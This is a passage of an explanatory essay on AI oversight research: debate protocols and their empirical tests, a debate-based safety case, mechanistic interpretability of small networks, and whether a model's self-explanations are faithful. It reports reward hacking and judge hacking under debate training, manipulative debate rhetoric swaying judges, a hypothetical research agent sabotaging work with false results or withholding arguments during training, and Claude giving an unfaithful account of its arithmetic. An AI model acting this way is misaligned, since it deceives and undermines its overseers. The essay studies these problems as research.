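A long argument is safer if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, 22 random checks have about a 90 per cent chance of finding one of them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument that is either small or robust in this way, but they believed many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. They also noted that experts often know things through experience and intuition. An expert who has to turn that knowledge into steps a layperson can check may produce an argument so long that the expert can't find the errors in it either.

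### Two ways to repair debate

One response is to make Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that does this. Bob goes through every step and names one that is wrong, and the human checks only that one. The human makes one check whether the argument has 1,000 steps or a million. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater's work stays manageable and the judge's work hardly grows.

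This requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and that is short enough for Alice to write down. Both debaters must also be able to predict accurately what a human would say about any step, because Bob uses those predictions to recognise bad steps.

Human judgements vary, so the protocol lets Alice state probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study, predicting that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The final answer must not be too sensitive to such probabilities, because the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of that sensitivity.

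After training, the debate still runs but no human takes part, and the paper counts Alice's output as "trusted" unless Bob points out a flaw. That trust is warranted only if Bob is good at finding flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved one of their main theorems in Lean, mostly to learn Lean, so a machine has verified that a version of the protocol works under its assumptions. The proof does not establish whether real models predict human judgement well enough to meet those assumptions. They list this as an open problem, along with what happens when the human judgement is itself wrong.

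*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the second response, which is for arguments too long to write out. In its protocol, Bob only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be sound and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice chooses which part to examine next.

In the earlier example of a flawed 1,000-step argument, Alice splits the argument into halves. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is, so he gives each half a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Alice picks one half and splits it, and Bob gives each quarter a 75 per cent chance. After about ten splits, one step is left, and Bob gives it a chance of roughly 99.9 per cent. In each round, Alice gains points by correctly saying whether Bob's last estimate was too high or too low. The protocol compares each estimate with the ones that follow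 it, and the final one with a human's verdict on the step.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't beat these estimates on average. She also receives points at the start for agreeing with Bob about the conclusion, which Bob has already rated as very unlikely. A debater therefore no longer gains by hiding a flaw from everyone, including itself.

As a result, honest arguments can lose. Even if all 1,000 steps are sound, Bob could give the same estimates and reject the conclusion, while being wrong about each step by only a tenth of a percentage point. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the right answer to every subclaim and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims make little difference to the conclusion.

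Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. This argument is stable because the majority would still hold even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless. A long mathematical proof is unstable because one bad step ruins it. When an argument is unstable, the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones and rejects both, which is why they say they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". They suggest that future protocols could send mathematical subclaims to Lean and keep debate for questions where evidence accumulates.

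The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as Alice makes only a few subclaims at a time. But the proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. It is unknown whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob. An earlier version of the paper also contained a hidden flaw in the way it defined stability, which made the main theorem wrong until three of the co-authors found and corrected it.

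### What happens with real judges

No theorem can settle whether real judges side with the truth. Irving and colleagues ran a first test in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar did best at passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8, probably because players could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest player could not point to a gap in the shape.

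Later experiments used text, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further. Another team found that year that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without one. This is a worry for the proposal because debaters who can quote from a hidden text are supplying missing facts, whereas a judge of a very capable system may have all the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

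Most studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), experimenters assign the adviser the right answer only half the time. Judges tend to agree with a strong adviser, so stronger advisers make them less accurate. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without working very well, so comparing judges' beliefs before and after the debate is more informative.

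Two studies tested debate with human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues used 100 claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In their debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The study included 507 human judgements across all its conditions, and each judge saw only one debate. The table gives the share of correct answers, including some from AI models that Carro and colleagues used as judges.

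| Judges and claims | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
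| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, science and technology | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people in both studies, and consultancy did not. But in the second study, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, more than four in ten people still chose the false statement after the debate. The percentages suggest that this group had only about 90 members, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were this confident. When the researchers combined judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy went from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

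The model judges are all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and their results are mixed. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for the small open model Gemma probably are not. Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where they found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

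Carro and colleagues came closest to testing understanding. After a debate about one claim, some judges had to answer a different question on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about a 1970s policy on supersonic aircraft might have to judge a claim about an accident in 2000. These judges were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about the same as those who answered the question under debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing. It also shows at most that the judges had changed their minds about the topic, since nobody asked them to reconstruct an argument.

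A debater can also win for reasons other than being right. In a preregistered study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in short detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches in a more manipulative style without changing the evidence in the story. This shifted verdicts towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate. But rewarding a system for winning would push it towards such rewrites.

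In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this kind of training on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce answers that the judge favoured, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a failure called *reward hacking*. Its best accuracy was 72.6 per cent. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent.

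The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. This result required a strict word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. They also told the judge to assess only the final answer. A solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer should therefore win, so the accuracy figures are not evidence that anyone verified the reasoning.

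### From winning debates to trusting a system

Even if debate training worked much better than this, a company would still need a reason to trust the trained system in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else the company would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in the paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a paper.

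The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays the game that well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Only the first claim is about skill at debating, and even that is hard to establish. A system might avoid certain arguments during training, such as good objections it would rather people didn't learn about, so that training never reinforces them. Its record of wins and losses wouldn't reveal this. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the system has not passed up rewards in this way, and they say nobody currently knows how to get them.

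The second claim connects winning to truth. Because debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check, Buhl and colleagues can't test this claim by comparing the system's answers with the truth. They compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every branch of the argument tree and asks a judge about every leaf. A proof could show that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, but the claim that the process would find the truth is a hypothesis. The hypothesis fails if human judges share a bias, or if a debater can use a word in one sense on one branch and in another sense on the next. The process also has to be stable, but they left the box for evidence of this blank in their diagram of the argument.

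For the third claim, the company would keep training the system by debate throughout its use, so that new kinds of question don't gradually make it less reliable. The fourth claim depends on the setting. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in one run and gets at most 1 per cent of them wrong makes at most ten bad moves. If sabotaging a paper unnoticed takes 50, the agent can't do it in one run, and the company wipes the data centre before the next. The argument fails if a single bad action could do the damage, because a 1 per cent error rate would still allow it.

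Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they restrict it to settings where serious harm would require many errors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, arguing that they tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues' safety case, which covers training as well as use and mostly serves to identify missing research. But their case does start from a training method and work towards safety, and it examines only one of its three threats, sabotaged research, in any detail.

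The sketch also mostly treats the system as a black box. Its evidence would come from the rules of the debate, the conduct of the judges and the limits on what the agent can do. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with independent arguments, including some based on understanding the model's internals. The arguments based on internals would at least be about the system itself, and a debater could not strengthen them by being persuasive.

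## Small neural networks explained more than once

Evidence about a model's internals comes mainly from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Each unit of a network, or *neuron*, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set in training, adds the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic, so it is easy to verify that a network gives a certain output, but much harder to explain what the arithmetic is for.

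Many researchers start with tiny networks that do one mathematical task. They can list every possible input and they already know the mathematics, so their explanations are more likely to be right than explanations of a large language model. Even so, researchers have proposed different explanations of the same kind of network.

### Adding numbers on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add whole numbers from 0 to 112 and go back to 0 after 112, as a clock goes back to 1 after 12. For example, 100 + 20 = 7. The main network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, and it learned to add the rest only much later in training.

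By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned:

1. Turn the first number into a position on a dial. On one of the network's dials, each increase of 1 turns the pointer by 14/113 of a full circle. The network stores the position as a sine and a cosine.
2. Do the same for the second number, and combine the two turns with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
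3. For each possible answer, turn the pointer back by that answer's angle and take the cosine. For the right answer, the pointer is back where it started and the score is 1.
4. Repeat this with four other dials, which turn by 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and add up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

With only one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is wrong by 8 turns the first dial 112/113 of a circle, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. It scores −0.99 on the dial that turns 35/113 of a circle for each unit of error. If all five dials count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

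The evidence for this explanation is strong. Scores of this form account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five dials' frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly.

The account may not apply to other networks that do the same sum. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock" and found that networks can also learn another, the "pizza", or run several methods in parallel. All of these can give the right answers, so checking the answers would not reveal which method a network uses.

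### Two explanations of a shuffle

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the dial account to a harder task. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs. The shuffles form a group, as do the numbers on the dial.

A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix, or square grid of numbers, to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer, giving the right answer the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Discarding the rest did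 not harm the network's performance, but removing the parts they took to be essential ruined it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and could find no evidence that it multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They concluded that its neurons sort shuffles into classes called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that move the bottom card to position 2. For instance, one neuron might help to establish whether the bottom card finishes on top:

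- The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it moves the bottom card to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- The second shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the card it brings to the top comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the bottom card to position 2, and the second brings the card in position 2 to the top. The contributions, −2 and 2, cancel. This happens only when the two positions match, so a total of zero means the bottom card finishes on top. If the second shuffle had brought up the card in position 4, the total would have been −4. The neuron would have output zero for this total too, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed to tell the two cases apart. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and their results together identify the combined shuffle.

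This account makes it unsurprising that the network works better if its neurons turn −4 into 4 instead of zero. When Stander and colleagues made that change, accuracy stayed perfect and the network's *loss*, a finer measure of its errors, went down. They point out that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

A reader can understand either account well enough to rebuild it and adapt it to six cards, and can also see why much of the evidence fits both. For the larger of the two representations that the network used, the matrix score of a possible answer is always one less than the number of cards it puts in the right place. The right answer, with all five cards in place, scores 4, and an answer with three cards in place scores 2. A network that multiplied matrices would therefore rank the answers in the same way as one that counted matching cards.

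Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the family of circuits that such networks learn, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered theirs. But Stander and colleagues also took the disagreement as a warning, and wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

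### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. They reasoned that someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger conclusion.

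Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The brute-force proof runs each network on all of them and counts the right answers, which average 99.92 per cent. Like the landlord's certificate with its ten million cases, the proof fully verifies the network's accuracy without explaining it.

The explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. If the input is 10, 20, 49 and 50, then 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest.

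A proof can use more or less of the network's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that if a network of this type is right about simpler inputs with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right about the more varied inputs built from them. Their shorter proofs also use the attention pattern to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives the amount of arithmetic in three of the proofs as a measure of their length.

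| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy, so the third proof shows that the average network gets at least 70.2 per cent of inputs right, although it actually gets almost all of them right.

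Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks whose attention came closer to depending only on the size of the numbers, as the explanation requires. This is some evidence that the strength of the guarantee measures how well the explanation fits the network.

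A wrong explanation can't lead to a false guarantee, because the proof doesn't assume that the explanation is true. The proof must allow for the worst possible behaviour of any part of the network that the explanation leaves out or gets wrong, so a bad explanation leads to a weak guarantee. The installer in the first section had no such protection, because a false claim about the sensor led to a false conclusion about the room.

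Allowing for the worst case is also the method's main difficulty. Suppose an explanation describes each of ten successive steps to within 10 per cent. In practice the errors may largely cancel, but if nobody can show why, the proof has to allow for all of them being in the same direction, which could make the result almost 160 per cent too large. Similarly, when Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a network can be reliable, and an explanation of it largely correct, without a short proof of either. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

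A compact proof verifies a claim about the actual weights, so a strong guarantee is good evidence of fit. It is less closely tied to understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by the virtues philosophers look for in explanations, credits compact proofs with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity. But simplicity here means less work for a computer, and a short computation won't necessarily make sense to a reader, just as Zagier's one-sentence proof still baffles people.

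### Testing the rival accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare the explanations of the card-shuffling networks. They trained 100 networks and wrote programs that turn an explanation into a guarantee:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of shuffles, find the idealised network's lead, which is how far it scores the right answer above the best wrong one.
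3. Find the most by which the real network's lead could fall short of that.
4. Count the pair as correct if the lead is larger than the possible shortfall.

If the lead is 10 and the shortfall is at most 6, the real network must be right. If the shortfall could reach 12, the pair doesn't count, even if the real network gets it right.

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network, because it doesn't specify exactly which numbers the neurons should use and the program had to use the worst case for everything left open. The matrix explanation doesn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

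They then proposed their own explanation. Three points can all be the same distance from each other on a flat surface, as the corners of a triangle, and four points can be in ordinary space, as the corners of a tetrahedron. Five points can be in four dimensions, and every shuffle of five cards corresponds to a movement that carries these points onto one another. In the new explanation, neurons use the positions of such points along a line, and there is a neuron for every pair of points. A neuron's response to one of its inputs has this form exactly when it fits both the pattern noticed by Chughtai and colleagues and the one noticed by Stander and colleagues.

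This explanation also makes the idealised network symmetrical, so its lead is the same for every pair of shuffles and the program has to run the network only once. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for brute force. Chughtai and colleagues had been surprised that networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The explanation accounts for this, because the common one needs only 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

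The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of those networks did not match the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. When they excluded the networks they could see were exceptions, the average guarantee rose from 50.4 to 91.7 per cent. They acknowledge that they understand only about half of the networks, and that they discovered the gaps by trying to write proofs and failing.

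They also repeated the earlier team's experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit. The results were similar, so the original experiments were weaker evidence than they had seemed. However, a guarantee of 0 per cent doesn't refute an explanation, because the result also depends on how someone translates the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues admit that their translation of the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The same problem arises in deciding whether a Lean statement captures a conjecture. Each rival account probably identified a real pattern in the neurons but not how the neurons combine, and a reader could not have discovered this from how clear either account was.

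### When the evidence fits several explanations

Large networks have too many inputs to list, so researchers usually test explanations by experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out two common tests. A group of components is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing the group makes the behaviour disappear, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that group is active. A connected group that reproduces a behaviour is called a *circuit*.

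Researchers often test an explanation of a network by overwriting some of its internal values and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test can mislead, because overwriting values may activate a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Similarly, connecting a battery to a spare wire could turn on a boiler, but this wouldn't show that the thermostat uses the wire. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 under the name *interpretability illusion*, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same name in 2021 for a different problem in BERT, an early language model. They found that a neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of texts and for a different concept in another.

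*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a group of neurons that passes the usual tests but does not store facts about capitals, as one might expect it to. A small language model had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for new countries. But replacing the selected neurons' values with the values they had for other countries also had almost no effect, because they give nearly the same output whatever the country. Their output therefore affects the model's answer while carrying little information about the country.

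A second experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with the values they had when the question was only about the hero, and three small models then usually gave the hero's name, or the equivalent intermediate answer in other questions. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Overwriting the whole group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. An explanation that credits one of these subsets is no better supported than an explanation that credits the other.

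Méloux and colleagues studied this problem, which they call *non-identifiability*, in networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. One network computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. The network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

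The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average as a series of logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Méloux and colleagues also chose two possible methods in advance and looked for them in the network. They found both, in a total of 159 versions that all passed a strict test. In that test, the experimenter changes an intermediate step of the method, makes the matching change to the neurons, and checks that both lead to the same output.

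As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that language models, which do many tasks, have fewer explanations, but it is not evidence that each has only one.

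Stricter tests can also help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone. A test that only checks whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour will accept either pathway. In this case, adding experiments on individual components leaves a single explanation, but more experiments may not always be enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if researchers may match an algorithm's steps to a network's activity in any way they like, they learn nothing from finding a match. They need to limit the permitted matches beforehand, which requires assumptions about how networks store information. *Position* (2026) urges researchers to state such assumptions, including the assumption that overwriting values does not activate a dormant circuit.

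### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

One reply is that having several explanations of the same network often doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues report that when Makelov and colleagues criticised one method, its developers answered that the method's explanations still allow people to predict and control the network. Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

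Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that are false as descriptions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses LIME, a method that fits a simple equation to a network's behaviour in cases close to the one being explained. Critics dismiss the equation as a rationalisation because it works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher replies, much as Páez does, that a simplified model can misrepresent a system and still help people understand it.

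*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares post-hoc explanations to those of human experts, whose accounts of their own decisions often don't match what they paid attention to. People rely on the experts anyway because of their track record. Oh argues that an approximate explanation is justified if its limits are explicit and people test it against evidence. This standard is sensible, but Oh applies it only to models that help scientists make discoveries, and excludes generative models, including language models.

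I think these replies work for explanations that people use only under conditions they have tested. They are less convincing when people look inside a network to predict what it will do in new conditions. The two formulations of mechanics agree about every case, whereas two circuits that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on the next one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that success on a test supports a broader claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail in the cases that matter.

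### What a safety auditor would need

Safety work depends heavily on such new conditions. Researchers hope that interpretability will let people audit a model by examining its computations as well as its outputs. Stander and colleagues share this hope but warn that "mistakenly trusting illusory interpretability techniques could be disastrous".

An auditor would rarely read a larger network directly. Ladner and Althoff (2026) explain in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually train a simpler stand-in, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a layer's activity as a short list of *features*. Each feature has a label based on the texts that activate it. In one of their examples, an auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a slight rewording that keeps the request's meaning, the main features concern workplace culture, and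 the auditor would let it through.

Researchers tested nine stand-ins for five small language models by searching for rewordings that changed the features. Replacing a single word with a synonym left roughly 8 to 16 of the top 20 features in place in the worst-affected layer, depending on the stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 remained. This doesn't prove the stand-ins were wrong, because the models themselves may have reacted differently to the new wording.

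Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to calculate how much a stand-in could differ from the model over a range of similar inputs. For GPT-2, an old language model, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. Retraining one stand-in reduced the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive a rewording. They attribute this to GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next word after 21 per cent of the one-word substitutions. An accurate description of an unstable model will also be unstable, so an auditor who wants consistent readings needs a more stable model as well as a better stand-in. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about a model's attention from a single input to a range of inputs around it.

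Neither approach yet gives a guarantee about a whole language model's performance. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to provide one by automating compact proofs, which people had written by hand for each network and task. The attempt uses a *crosscoder*, a stand-in for the model that describes many layers with one list of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model.

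The experiments mostly used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and they ran into the same difficulty as before. At each layer, the proof must multiply the largest possible error so far by the most that the layer could amplify it, then add the layer's own error. If every layer could double the error and add 0.1, the total would be 1.5 after four layers and more than 100 after ten. The resulting guarantee was informative for a single layer of a certain type but worthless for the whole model.

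Part of the error comes from features that jointly affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates at each neuron. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved about 60 per cent of the layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. These features explain the layer better, but the explanation is still far from a proof about the model.

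Even a strong guarantee for a whole model would cover only the property someone had specified. Correctness was easy to specify for the card-shuffling networks because each pair of shuffles has exactly one right answer. Gross and colleagues note that their method can handle any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. An auditor worried about deception would first have to define it precisely enough for a program to check.

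## When a model explains its own answer

An auditor who can't read a model's computations could ask the model how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company made. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

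This is a sound argument that the answer is 95, and a schoolchild can follow it. But it doesn't seem to be how Claude found the answer. When the researchers traced the computation, they saw two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other worked out only the last digit, from a memorised table of single-digit sums.

| | What Claude described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
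| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5 |
| Size | Carry the 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | Something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92 |
| Answer | 9 tens and 5 ones make 95 | The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

The two methods would produce different errors. A person who forgets to carry gets 85. If Claude's estimate were 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, a mistake that a reader would have no reason to expect from Claude's explanation.

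Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, which mostly describe how people add. It learned to do sums because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. This process doesn't force the explanation to match the method.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. Faithfulness is therefore a kind of fit between an explanation and the process that produced a model's output. Claude's account of the sum is highly plausible but largely unfaithful.

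Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that has learned to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations will sound right, but there's no guarantee that they have anything to do with the system's decision. They warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong, and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem.

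### How the researchers traced the sum

The account with two paths is an explanation too, so it also needs evidence of fit. Lindsey and colleagues arrived at it by *circuit tracing*:

1. Build a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons.
2. Run the stand-in on one prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns, and add a correction wherever the stand-in's values differ from the model's.
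3. Draw a graph of how strongly each feature influences the others and the answer. Drop the weak links and group related features by hand.
4. Return to the real model, suppress or swap a group of features, and see whether the results match the graph.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the stand-in, not the model itself. In the team's tests on this sum, suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not change the last digit. If the model were using the school method, the two should not be this independent, because the tens depend on the 1 carried from the ones.

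The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit. But it isn't evidence against carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the school method would also give 1998.

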